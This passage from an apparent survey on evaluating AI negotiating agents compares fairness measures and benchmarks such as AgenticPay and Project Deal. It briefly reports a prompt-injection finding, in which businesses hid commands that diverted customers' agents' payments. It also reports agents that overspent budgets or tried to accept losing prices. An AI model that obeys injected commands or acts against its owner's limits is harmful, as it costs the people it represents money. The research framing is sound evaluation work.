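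Some buyers' agents also spent more than their owners had budgeted. Those using Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases and those using GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with less than 5% for each of the other seven models. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an account of the study from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent negotiated the price down from $1,000 to $900 and bought the phone. An owner will notice a mistake like that on the next bank statement, but is unlikely to notice paying 2% more than a better agent would have.

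### When the difference lies in the instructions

Some people can be represented better than others even when their agents run on the same model. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked participants to write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote a playbook for both roles and could test it in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Their bonus depended on how much of the surplus their agents won. Everyone therefore had the same goal and alternatives, so differences in taste or need could not explain why some did better.

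The results still varied widely. Numerical summaries of the prompts' text accounted for about 63% of the variation, and the researchers' measures of personal characteristics for about 17%. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals *machine fluency* and suggest that it may become a new source of inequality. They also had people negotiate over the same car directly. According to Grigory Bronevetsky's (2026) summary of a talk by Imas, the most common result between people was an even split, and the gap between men and women reversed when agents negotiated. A person who bargains well may therefore lose that advantage by delegating to an agent.

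In this study, changing the model made little difference. Project Deal seems to show the reverse. Its participants could ask for aggressive bargaining, but those who did were not significantly more likely to sell their items, and they paid no less as buyers. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, their advantage was no longer statistically significant.

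The conflict, which Anthropic acknowledges, is smaller than it looks because the two studies tested different kinds of instructions. Project Deal took its instructions from a short interview and compared only the aggressive ones with the rest. Participants in the Camry study wrote whole strategies and revised them after seeing how they performed, which left much more room for skill. Asking an agent to be tough is a small part of such a strategy. The MIT competition, in which every agent ran on the same model, also found large differences between sets of instructions. Anthropic's result is good evidence that asking an agent to be aggressive does little to make up for a weak model, but it is not good evidence that instructions don't matter.

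Anthropic assigned models at random, so it can attribute the price gaps to the model with some confidence, but neither study assigned instructions at random. Prompts that did well may have come from people who spent longer testing them. If so, giving everyone the same time or a good template could reduce the inequality.

### Who gains in a larger market

An agent also has to choose whom to deal with, which can matter as much as haggling. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors, and businesses' agents answered questions and sent offers. Its main measure was consumer welfare, the value customers received minus the price they paid. The simulation left out businesses' costs, so the results can't show how customers and businesses divided the surplus.

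Depending on the model and the type of business, customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues conclude that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If agents in real markets behave the same way, a business could gain more from replying faster than from lowering its price, and customers would miss any cheaper offers that came later.

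The choice of model also affected how easily a dishonest business could win customers. Some businesses in the simulation hid commands in their descriptions for customers' agents to follow. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B, this often diverted every payment to the dishonest business, while agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. Tricking an agent into a purchase is a much clearer case of unfair advantage than selling a ruby for $65 instead of $35. Yet a customer whose agent was tricked could still receive the meal they had asked for at a price they could accept, and have no reason to complain.

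## Measures of how surplus is divided

People may be content with a bad deal, so an evaluator needs to measure the division of surplus directly. Researchers can do this in a simulated negotiation because they set both sides' limits and can therefore calculate each side's gain. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), an experiment with language models in four languages, notes that negotiation researchers had already called for measuring how value is allocated as well as whether agreements occur. But different measures can give very different impressions of the same deal.

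### Four measures

Each of these measures turns the gains of n parties, x₁ to xₙ, into one number.

- *Smallest share*: the surplus share of whoever gets least.
- *Gini coefficient*: the average difference between the parties' gains, divided by twice the average gain, or Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ). It is 0 when everyone gains the same.
- *Jain's index*: the square of the total gain, divided by n times the sum of the squared gains, or (Σᵢ xᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ xᵢ²). It is 1 when everyone gains the same.
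- *Normalised Nash product*: the product of the gains, divided by the product that an equal split of the same total would give. For two parties with surplus shares s and 1 − s, it is 4s(1 − s).

Jain's index comes from computer networking. Rajendra Jain, Dah-Ming Chiu and William Hawe proposed it in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation* (1984). They wanted a number that was easy to interpret. If someone divides $20 equally among 10 people out of 100 and gives the other 90 nothing, the index is 0.10, the fraction of people who received money.

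| Measure | 50/50 | 75/25 | 95/5 | Possible range for two parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest share | 50% | 25% | 5% | 0 to 50% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1 − Gini | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Jain's index | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Normalised Nash product | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0 to 1 |

With two parties, all of these measures depend only on the smaller share, so they rank any set of splits in the same order. They differ in how bad a lopsided split looks. The two-party Gini coefficient is 0.5 minus the smaller share, so it never exceeds 0.5. Perolat and colleagues defined equality as 1 − Gini in their study of apple-gathering agents, and later researchers adopted the definition. By that definition, equality is 0.55 when one party takes 95% and 0.5 when one party takes everything. A reader who assumes the scale starts at 0 will think such deals are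 about half fair.

The normalised Nash product ranges from 0 to 1 but hardly changes near an equal split, so a 60/40 split still scores 0.96. The smallest share is the easiest of the four measures to interpret, and for two parties the other three can be calculated from it.

In a group of n agents, the lowest possible value of 1 − Gini is 1/n. If one agent takes a fraction k of the total and the others split the rest equally, the Gini coefficient is k − 1/n. When a profit-seeking newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents in the fishing simulation by Piatti and colleagues, equality fell to 71.7 out of 100. By this formula, the newcomer took about 48% of the catch if the other four caught equal amounts.

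*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Four copies of a model draw on a shared pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, back up to at most $120. In one version, a "king" moves last and may take everything that the three "peasants" have left. When GPT-4o-mini played all four roles, the king took 96% of what remained and the pool collapsed in the first round. The equality score was still 0.65. By the formula above, the king would have received about 60% of the payoffs and each peasant about 13%.

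In another version, where the king could also lie about the size of the pool, Grok-4.1's equality score fell by 75%. This is the largest fall the formula allows with four agents, from 1 to 0.25, and it means that one agent got everything.

An evaluator can correct for the limited range by multiplying the Gini coefficient by n/(n − 1). For two parties, this doubles the coefficient, so a 95/5 split scores 0.90, the difference between the two shares.

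In groups, the measures can also disagree about which of two divisions is worse. Suppose four parties divide 100 units.

| Division | Smallest share | Gini coefficient | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 1% | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 34, 33, 33, 0 | 0% | 0.26 | 0.75 |

The second division is slightly worse when measured by the smallest share, because one party gets nothing. The first is much worse when measured by the Gini coefficient or Jain's index. The choice of measure depends on whether the evaluation is concerned with one party taking nearly everything or one party being left out. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) addresses the second concern. The original benchmark reported how often five or six parties accepted a deal. The new study added the sum, minimum and product of the parties' payoffs, with the minimum included to show whether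 a group is ignoring one member's interests.

None of the four measures identifies who got the most, since swapping two parties' gains leaves all four unchanged. In Borah's version with the lying king, the model o3 scored 0.95 for equality. Its peasants took more than a fair share of the sustainable harvest in 57% of their decisions, and its king did so in 34%. An evaluator looking for exploitation by the stronger party therefore also needs the average surplus share for each role.

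### Gains instead of payoffs

These measures describe how the surplus is divided only if the evaluator applies them to gains over the disagreement point. Jain and colleagues prove that giving everyone the same extra amount raises their index unless the division was already equal. That makes sense for network capacity, but it is misleading when the extra amount does not come from the deal.

In the price negotiation between 60 and 100, a price of 98 gives the seller a gain of 38 and the buyer a gain of 2, for a Gini coefficient of 0.45. If an evaluator also counts 100 units that each party already owned, the totals become 138 and 102. The Gini coefficient then falls to 0.075 and Jain's index rises from 0.55 to 0.98, although the deal hasn't changed. The same problem arises in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An extortioner who gains three times as much as a fully cooperative opponent averages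 a raw payoff of 3.73, compared with the opponent's 1.91. The opponent gets 34% of the total raw payoff but only 25% of the total gains.

The evaluator must also divide by the right amount. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, a benchmark of more than 80,000 games between language models, score the fairness of a price p as

1 − 4 × ((p − midpoint) / M)²

The midpoint is halfway between the seller's and buyer's valuations, and M is the overall scale of prices in the game. Suppose M is 100, the seller values the item at 80 and the buyer values it at 100. A price of 100 leaves the buyer with no gain, but it is only 10 away from the midpoint of 90, so the fairness score is 0.96. If the formula divided by the surplus of 20 instead of by M, the score would be 0. In the benchmark's results for price negotiations, changing the rules moved efficiency by up to 19 percentage points and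 fairness by less than 3. Dividing by M may partly explain why fairness changed so little.

Loss-making deals cause a different problem, because the measures assume that no gain is negative. At a price of 105, the seller gains 45 and the buyer loses 5. The Gini coefficient is then 0.63 and Jain's index is 0.39, both outside their normal two-party ranges. The product of the gains is negative, which indicates a problem, but if both sides lost 5, the product would be +25, the same as if both had gained 5.

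An evaluator should therefore separate out these deals before calculating anything else. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) separately reports the share of outcomes that leave neither side worse off than no deal. Counting loss-making deals as failures to agree would instead hide the harm to the losing side. Dropping them is even worse, because a seller that closed half its deals at 80 and half at 105 would appear to split every surplus equally. The buyer's average surplus share over all the deals, including the losses, is 18.75%.

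Failed negotiations leave no surplus to divide, so each side's share is undefined. Shapira and colleagues give them a fairness score of 1, because both sides get the same amount. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* adds a tiny number to the denominator of the Gini coefficient to avoid dividing by zero, so a population with no resources left would score as perfectly equal. These choices are defensible if a paper reports efficiency alongside fairness, as both do. But a fairness average that includes failed negotiations can rise just because the agents agree less often.

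### AgenticPay and the price of combining measures

Equality measures do not reflect the size of the gains, and they can fall even when nobody loses. If two parties gain 10 each, Jain's index is 1. If one gains 30 instead and the other still gains 10, the index drops to 0.80. *How to measure efficiency?* (2007) points out that the outcome with the best index value may therefore be inefficient. One response is to combine efficiency and equality in a single score.

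*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a benchmark for buying and selling agents. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. Some have one buyer and one seller, while others have several of each. The agents see product images and negotiate a whole contract, which might include the length of a lease or a returns policy as well as a price. Changing the price only moves money between the parties, but changing the other terms can increase the total surplus. For example, if a tenant strongly prefers a short lease and the landlord hardly minds, a short lease at a higher rent can benefit both.

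The researchers divide each side's gain by the largest joint surplus that any contract could have produced, which gives r_b for the buyer and r_s for the seller. They score the quality of the deal as

Q = 4 × r_b × r_s

Q is 1 only when the parties realise the whole surplus and split it equally. A lower score doesn't show whether they missed a better contract, split the gain unequally, or both. If they realise 60% of the surplus and split it equally, each gets 0.30, and Q is 4 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.36. If they realise all of it and split it 90/10, Q is also 4 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.36.

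The two parts are easy to separate. Let e be the efficiency, r_b + r_s, and let s be the buyer's surplus share, r_b / e. Then r_b = s × e and r_s = (1 − s) × e, so

Q = e² × 4s(1 − s)

The first factor is efficiency squared. The second is the normalised Nash product of the split, which does not depend on how much surplus the parties realised. The factors are 0.36 and 1 in the wasteful deal, and 1 and 0.36 in the lopsided one. If an evaluator reports e and s separately, readers can still calculate Q for each deal.

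Wasting 10% of the surplus lowers Q by 19%, and so does moving from an equal split to about 72/28. The Nash product is one of many possible compromises between efficiency and equality. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes a family of scores with an adjustable parameter, α. When α is 0, the score is the total gain. When α is 1, maximising the score gives the Nash solution, and higher values of α put more weight on equality.

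Suppose the parties' gains are 90 and 10. With α at 1, a small transfer to the poorer party leaves the score unchanged if the richer party loses 9 units for every unit the poorer party receives. With α at 2, the richer party loses 81 units for every unit received. An evaluator cannot determine from the data which of these rates is right, so a single combined score contains a moral judgement that readers may not notice.

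AgenticPay ranks models by a score that also depends on whether they reach a deal and how quickly. A first-round deal scores 20 + 80Q, and the score shrinks by 1% with each later round. A first-round deal that gives one side the entire surplus therefore still scores 20 out of 100, while a failed negotiation scores about −3.

### What AgenticPay found

Liu and colleagues tested five models, each playing both buyer and seller. The table's two gains columns count failed negotiations and loss-making deals as zero. The last column is the second gains column divided by the first, so it gives more weight to deals with a larger surplus.

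| Model | Timeouts | Score out of 100 | Average joint gain | Average gain of the worse-off side | Worse-off side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 42.3 | 0.54 | 0.148 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 35.6 | 0.41 | 0.119 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 34.8 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 5.7% | 25.1 | 0.35 | 0.083 | 24% |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 22.9 | 0.29 | 0.085 | 29% |

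The agents nearly always reached an agreement before time ran out, but their contracts realised only 57 to 67% of the possible surplus on average, depending on the model.

Even those figures may overstate how well the weaker models did. InternVL3-38B's contracts realised 57% of the possible surplus on average, but the average over all its tasks was 29%. Timeouts affected only 8.2% of its tasks, and the only other outcomes that count as zero are loss-making deals, so a large fraction of its agreements probably left one side worse off than no deal.

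The last column suggests that the models differed much less in how they divided the surplus than in how much they realised. The best and worst models overall both produced splits of roughly 70/30. The combined score alone does not show that most of the difference between Gemini and InternVL comes from the size of the gains rather than the fairness of the deals.

The researchers also counted deals that were both nearly efficient, meaning within 5 percentage points of the largest possible surplus, and balanced, meaning r_b × r_s was at least 0.20. This test of balance was fairly lenient, since a fully efficient deal passes with any split between about 28/72 and 72/28. For every model, at most 8.9% of agreements met both conditions.

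Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached near-full efficiency in 21.2% of its agreements, more often than any other model, but only 8.5% of its agreements were both near-fully efficient and balanced. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5% and 8.1%. About 40% of Claude's efficient agreements were therefore balanced, compared with 56% of GPT-5.4's. Liu and colleagues conclude that negotiations can fail on efficiency and fairness independently, which is a good reason not to combine the two into one measure.

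Rankings of close competitors also depend on the measure. GPT-5.4 has a higher combined score than Claude Sonnet 4.6, partly because it timed out less often, but Claude is slightly ahead on the joint gain, the worse-off side's gain and the plain product of the gains.

### Distance from a reference split

All the measures so far treat an equal split as the ideal, so they penalise other divisions even when those are fair. An evaluator can instead choose a reference split and measure how far the actual division departs from it. For two parties, the simplest measure is one party's actual share of the surplus minus its reference share. Keeping the sign shows which party got too much. For groups, half the sum of the absolute differences gives the fraction of the surplus that would have to change hands to reach the reference split.

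Jain's index can also be calculated relative to a reference allocation. Jain and colleagues give the example of two customers who share a resource, one of whom pays twice as much as the other. They divide each customer's amount by what that customer has a right to, so the index is 1 when the customer who pays more gets two-thirds. Someone must still decide what each customer has a right to. *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) notes that when the index is calculated from each user's allocation as a fraction of demand, it always favours proportional division, even for problems where another rule fits better.

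Bargaining theory offers two reference points, the Nash solution and the split that Rubinstein's model predicts from the parties' patience. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* divides the average product of the parties' gains by the average product at the Nash solution. For a single sale at 98, this gives 76/400, or 0.19, the same as the normalised Nash product.

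The ratio is less informative when many negotiations are pooled, because the product grows with the square of the surplus. Suppose one negotiation has a surplus of 400, split equally, and another has a surplus of 40, split 95/5. The ratio for the two together is 0.99, so the lopsided deal barely lowers it. Calculating the ratio for each negotiation and then averaging gives 0.60.

A split can be closer to equal but further from the reference split. When a very impatient buyer faced a patient seller in Liang and Xu's negotiations, the buyer's share under their version of Rubinstein's theory was 13% of the surplus, but buyers got 40% on average.

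| Buyer/seller split | Normalised Nash product | Distance from the theoretical split |
|---|---|---|
| 13/87 | 0.45 | 0 points |
| 40/60 (actual) | 0.96 | 27 points |
| 50/50 | 1 | 37 points |

The agents scored very well on equality but badly on distance from the theoretical split, where an equal split would have scored even worse. These results don't really conflict, because the two scores measure different things. The theoretical split is a prediction of what rational players would do, so a large distance from it means that the sellers' agents didn't use their advantage, which gives the buyers no reason to complain. If the buyers were impatient because they were desperate, fairness might require moving away from the theoretical split and towards equality. Distance from a reference split is evidence of unfairness only if there is some reason to think the reference split is fair.

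The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is more defensible for groups because it rewards each member for what it adds. In one example, A owns a delivery van, and B and C have goods to deliver. A and B together can gain 60, and so can A and C. All three can gain only 90, because the van is nearly full. There is no gain without A, or with A alone. A member's Shapley value is the increase in gain it brings when it joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

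| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 20 | 20 |

If the three agents get 30 each, the Gini coefficient is 0, but A gets 20 less than its Shapley value, a shortfall of 22% of the surplus. If they split the gain 50, 20 and 20, the distance from the Shapley values is 0, but the Gini coefficient is 0.22. An evaluator who looked only at equality would flag the second division, though A could defend it by pointing out that nobody gains anything without the van.

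B and C could object that this credits A for owning the van, which A may not have acquired fairly. The Shapley value takes ownership as given, so it can't settle complaints of this kind, which are the subject of Roemer's account of exploitation. It also requires an estimate of what every possible subgroup could have gained, and ten agents can form 1,023 subgroups.

Researchers in this literature sometimes use Shapley's formula to divide credit among statistical factors instead of gains among agents. Liang and Xu use it this way when they report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. The 90% figure does not measure how buyers and sellers divided the gains.

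### Is a larger share a better result?

Benchmarks for negotiating agents usually treat a larger share of the surplus as a sign of skill. TERMS-Bench, for instance, ranks models by the surplus they capture. AgenticPay reports both this kind of score and one for balance, which shows how far the two can conflict. Its buyer's and seller's scores replace the Q in the overall score with that side's own gain. The table gives the scores for fully efficient deals in the first round.

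| Buyer/seller split | Overall score | Buyer's score | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 90/10 | 49 | 92 | 28 |

Moving from the first deal to the second improves the buyer's score by 50% and cuts the overall score by 50%. Training a buying agent on the buyer's score would produce a very different agent from training it on the overall score.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, treat an agent's failure to take a larger share as a weakness. They had copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B negotiate a car sale with ten terms, and in some conditions they gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. The agents understood the list, but often used it to accommodate the other side rather than to bargain harder. When only the seller had a list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. The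 paper describes such agents as exploitable.

They are right from the seller's point of view. Someone who hires an agent to sell a car presumably wants a good price, so an agent that gives away its advantage does the job badly. But the information raised the two sides' combined score from 1.096 when neither had it to 1.148 when both did, where 1 is the best possible result for one side alone. An evaluator concerned with both parties could count this behaviour as a modest success.

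When one side's share rises, the other's falls by the same amount, so the average share stays at 50% even if every developer trains agents to take more. A company whose model represents both buyers and sellers has even less reason to treat a higher share as progress. Training agents to find better contracts, by contrast, can benefit both sides.

For these reasons, an evaluator should report surplus shares without assuming that higher is better. A share far below the reference split suggests that an agent is failing its owner. A share far above it is a reason to check how the agent got it, since an agent can raise its share by lying or applying pressure as well as by skill. Qian and colleagues similarly recommend measuring not only the agreement rate and the surplus, but also an agent's strategic behaviour and whether its strategy fits the intentions, risk attitude and norms of the person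 it represents.

### When nobody knows the limits

Calculating each side's share of the surplus requires knowing both sides' reservation prices. AgenticPay can use these prices for scoring because it sets them, though it hides each agent's price from the other side. In real markets, people keep their reservation prices to themselves, so nobody can score a negotiation between two strangers' agents in the same way.

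Asking the parties for their limits is unreliable because they can misreport them. Suppose a seller would accept as little as 60, a buyer would pay up to 100, and they agree on 80, which splits the surplus equally. If the seller tells the evaluator that its limit was 75, it appears to have gained only 5 to the buyer's 20, so the dishonest seller looks like the victim of an 80/20 split. Instructions that owners gave their agents beforehand are better evidence, but owners may distort those too if they know that someone will use them to judge the deal.

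Behaviour puts some limits on how much surplus each side could have gained. If a seller accepts 98 for one item and 70 for an identical one on the same day, the seller must have gained at least 28 from the sale at 98, assuming both items cost the seller the same. The buyer's gain is harder to estimate, because paying 98 shows only that the item was worth at least that much to the buyer, who may have gained almost nothing or a great deal.

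Some useful comparisons don't require reservation prices. If two buyers pay 80 and 98 for the same item from the same seller, the second is 18 worse off than they would have been at the first buyer's price, whatever their reservation prices were. Anthropic compared prices for the same belongings this way in Project Deal. A price difference may also be more useful than a surplus share for judging exploitation by Wertheimer's standard.

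The objection therefore limits where evaluators can use surplus shares. They can calculate the shares in tests before deployment and monitor price differences afterwards. An agent that took 95% of the surplus in tests deserves closer monitoring, even if nobody can calculate its share in the market.

### Comparing one party's gain with another's

A deeper objection to the smallest share, the Gini coefficient and Jain's index is that they all require a common unit for comparing different parties' gains. Ten dollars can matter a great deal to a poor buyer and hardly at all to a large company. Economists call how much a person values an outcome *utility*, and many doubt that there is any common unit for comparing different people's utilities.

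The Nash solution can be found without a common unit for the two sides' gains. Changing the units of one side's gains multiplies the product of the gains by the same amount for every deal, so the same deal still has the highest product. But describing the result as a 50/50 or 95/5 split requires a common unit.

One way to create such a unit is to score each side from 0 at its walk-away point to 1 at its ideal outcome, as Cosentino and colleagues do. The scores depend heavily on the choice of endpoints. Their experiment sets the walk-away point at the worst contract the rules allow, so every other contract counts as a gain, however bad its terms.

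The scores also depend on each side's ideal outcome. In the earlier example of a regulation that forbids prices below 80, a price of 80 gives both sides the same gain in money, but the buyer scores 1 and the seller 0.5. Equalising the scores gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so treating equal scores as fair means adopting that solution's view of fairness.

AgenticPay uses money instead, with a fixed monetary value for each non-price term for each side. Liu and colleagues rescored the same contracts under other assumptions to check how much this matters. When they assumed that each extra improvement in the non-price terms was worth less than the last, the average product of the gains rose from 0.064 to 0.071 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 0.075 to 0.068 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which moved Claude into first place. The proprietary models stayed ahead of the open-weight ones under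 all the assumptions tested, so that result is more reliable than the order of the top two.

Money seems the best measure for most commercial deals, provided that evaluators describe the result accurately. They can report that one side got 95% of the monetary gain even if no one can compare the two sides' happiness. To judge welfare, they also need to know who the parties are. If the side that got 5% is also the poorer one, the monetary figure probably understates how much the additional 45% from an even split would have mattered to it. Comparing the same party's results with different agents avoids this problem because it doesn't involve comparing one person's gain with another's.

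## Testing cooperation and division together

An evaluation can measure cooperation and division in the same negotiations if its designers plan for both. For price negotiations, the design has six steps:

1. Fix each side's reservation price, and what it gets without a deal, before the agents start.
2. Include cases in which no price could benefit both sides.
3. Run every case again with the roles swapped.
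4. Match each agent with different agents as well as with copies of itself, including much stronger and much weaker ones.
5. Vary what each side could get elsewhere and what it knows about the other.
6. Report the shares for every pairing and role, with their spread.

The same steps work for social dilemmas if each agent's own cooperation rate replaces the agreement rate and mutual defection serves as the disagreement point.

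Researchers often skip the second step. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models in three kinds of market, but its price negotiations covered only cases where a deal could benefit both sides. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price in 13 of 270 negotiations with a copy of itself. In one, a buyer who valued the item at 41.4 tried to accept a price of 55, although its private explanation ended with a decision to reject. The researchers' software blocked all 13 deals, but evaluators should still count such attempts because an agent may later work without that safeguard.

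An evaluator can test whether an agent uses its alternatives by varying them. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 100 usually pays 94, a gain of 6. If it still pays 94 after the evaluator gives it an alternative worth 10, the deal counts as loss-making because the buyer gains less than the alternative was worth.

### Swapping roles without hiding the split

Swapping roles helps separate an agent's skill from the advantages of its position, but averaging over both roles can make a very unequal market look equal. Suppose agents A and B always trade at a price of 96, when the seller would accept as little as 60 and the buyer would pay as much as 100. The seller gains 36 from each trade and the buyer gains 4, but if A and B each sell half the time, both average 20.

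| Seller | Buyer | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90% | 10% |
| B | A | 10% | 90% |
| Average | | 50% | 50% |

The average correctly suggests that A and B bargain equally well, but it doesn't show that every deal was split 90/10. Outside a test, people don't alternate between roles like this. A shopper is nearly always the buyer and would get 10% each time.

Erdogan and colleagues' shortest negotiations provide a real case. One agent named a price, and the other could only accept or reject it. These are the average shares when GPT-5.1 sold to a copy of itself.

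| What both agents knew | Seller's share if the seller named the price | Seller's share if the buyer named it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| That some price would benefit both | 68.8% | 27.4% | 48% |
| The exact cost and value | 97.3% | 0.4% | 49% |

With exact information, whoever named the price took nearly everything, as bargaining theory predicts for a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The average changed by less than one percentage point.

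Opposite splits can't cancel out if the evaluator finds the smaller share in each deal before averaging. In the invented example, the average is then 10% instead of 50%. The spread matters too, because an average share of 15% for buyers could come from a hundred deals at a price of 94, or from 75 deals at 100, where the buyer gains nothing, and 25 at 76.

### Choosing the opponents

*Cross-play* means testing an agent against different agents instead of copies of itself. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) compared leading models in pairs across several games and found that some consistently dominated weaker ones. The models didn't converge on one way of playing, so an agent's results against a copy of itself are a poor guide to its results against others.

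The size of the capability gap between agents also affects outcomes. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games among over 30 models, and measures capability partly by the LMArena Elo ranking. More capable agents raised the joint gain but also took more from weaker opponents. The gap had less effect in treaty bargaining than when agents divided items or a public budget, so tests need more than one type of game. The paper calls the most lopsided play exploitative, but its measures show only that the outcomes were unequal.

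A model's rank also measures only part of an agent's capability. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues added scaffolding (extra steps and prompts around the model), and weaker models improved much more than the strongest ones. Evaluators should therefore test agents with the scaffolding they will have when deployed.

Even with results for every pairing of models, researchers must decide how much weight to give each one, because a hard bargainer's average rises with every soft opponent that the organisers enter. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had language models divide a set of items that each side valued differently. They addressed the weighting problem by treating the choice of model as a strategy in a larger game, or *meta-game*. They estimated the payoffs for different combinations of models, then looked for equilibria, in which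 no player would gain by switching to another model.

Suppose owners can choose a soft agent or a hard one, and each negotiation is over a surplus of 100. Two soft agents agree 98% of the time and split the surplus equally. A hard agent and a soft one also agree 98% of the time, but the hard one takes 80% of the surplus. Two hard agents agree only 60% of the time and split the surplus equally when they do. The table gives the average gains, counting failed negotiations as zero.

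| Your agent | Your gain against a soft agent | Your gain against a hard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 49 | 20 |
| Hard | 78 | 30 |

The hard agent is the better choice whatever the other side uses, so the only equilibrium is for both sides to use one. Each then gains 30, whereas each would gain 49 if both used soft agents. This makes the choice of agent a prisoner's dilemma. A round-robin tournament would rank the hard agent first, with an average of 54 to the soft agent's 34.5, but would not show that everyone is worse off if everyone follows the ranking.

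The meta-game, in which each player picks a model, goes beyond a ranking by predicting which models owners will choose. *CoopEval* charts its payoffs in the same form. The prediction depends on owners knowing how the agents perform and caring only about their own gain, and neither is certain. For instance, the participants in Anthropic's Project Deal mostly failed to notice which of their agents had done better.

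### What the agents know about each other

The information an evaluator gives agents about each other can change both how many deals they make and how the gains are divided. Erdogan and colleagues varied this information while keeping the cases and rules the same. With *coarse* disclosure, bargaining agents learned only whether some price would benefit both, while agents in auctions learned who valued the item most and whose costs were lowest, but no amounts. With *full* disclosure, agents learned everyone's exact values and costs.

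Each auction had three buyers and three sellers, who each submitted one price at the same time. The market paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint between the two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Full disclosure lowered the total gain for nine of the ten models.

| Model | Share of possible gains, coarse disclosure | Share of possible gains, full disclosure |
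|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The agents' prices still paired the right buyers with the right sellers. If every pair with something to gain had traded, those trades would have realised over 99% of the possible gains. But agents who knew the exact figures demanded more. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and a seller's cost is 60. Without exact figures, the buyer might bid 85 and the seller might ask 75, and they trade at 80. If each knows the other's limit, the buyer might bid 65 and the seller might ask 95. Because the bid is below the ask and they get only one try, they lose a sale worth 40 between them.

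In bargaining, where agents can revise their prices, full disclosure sometimes produced more deals on worse terms. The table uses the normalised Nash product, which is 1 for an equal split and 0 when one side gets everything.

| Model | Disclosure | Agreement rate | Average Nash product of its deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages | Coarse | 70% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.1, four messages | Full | 93.3% | 0.24 |
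| Grok 4.7, six messages | Coarse | 80% | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Full | 100% | 0.17 |

If all of GPT-5.1's deals within each condition had the same split, these scores would correspond to a change from 70/30 to about 94/6. An evaluator who looked only at the agreement rate would have recommended full disclosure.

This did not happen with every model. When negotiations could last six messages, full disclosure improved the overall bargaining score, which counts failed negotiations as zero, for seven of the ten models. Each condition also covered only 30 negotiations, so the rise in GPT-5.1's agreement rate amounts to seven more deals, from 21 to 28. The auction result is better supported, since all six pairings of four different models also lost 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

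Unequal information had a more predictable effect. In a smaller set of auctions with four models, sellers got a larger share of the gains when only they had exact figures, and a smaller share when only the buyers did. An evaluation that always gives both sides the same information would miss this source of advantage.

### A scorecard

Six entries are enough to show both how often two agents cooperate and how they divide the gains. Suppose agents A and B negotiate 200 times, with a seller who needs at least 60 and a buyer who will pay at most 100. In another 100 cases, the buyer will pay at most 50, so they should not make a deal. Each agent is the seller in half of each set. The reference split is 50/50 because neither side has special costs, needs or alternatives. The evaluator then repeats the first 200 cases with a stronger agent, C, in place of B.

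| Entry | A sells to B | B sells to A | Both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate where a deal could benefit both | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Efficiency | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Smallest share | 15% (B) | 25% (B) | 20% (B) |
| Distance from the 50/50 reference split | 35 points in A's favour | 25 points in A's favour | 30 points in A's favour |
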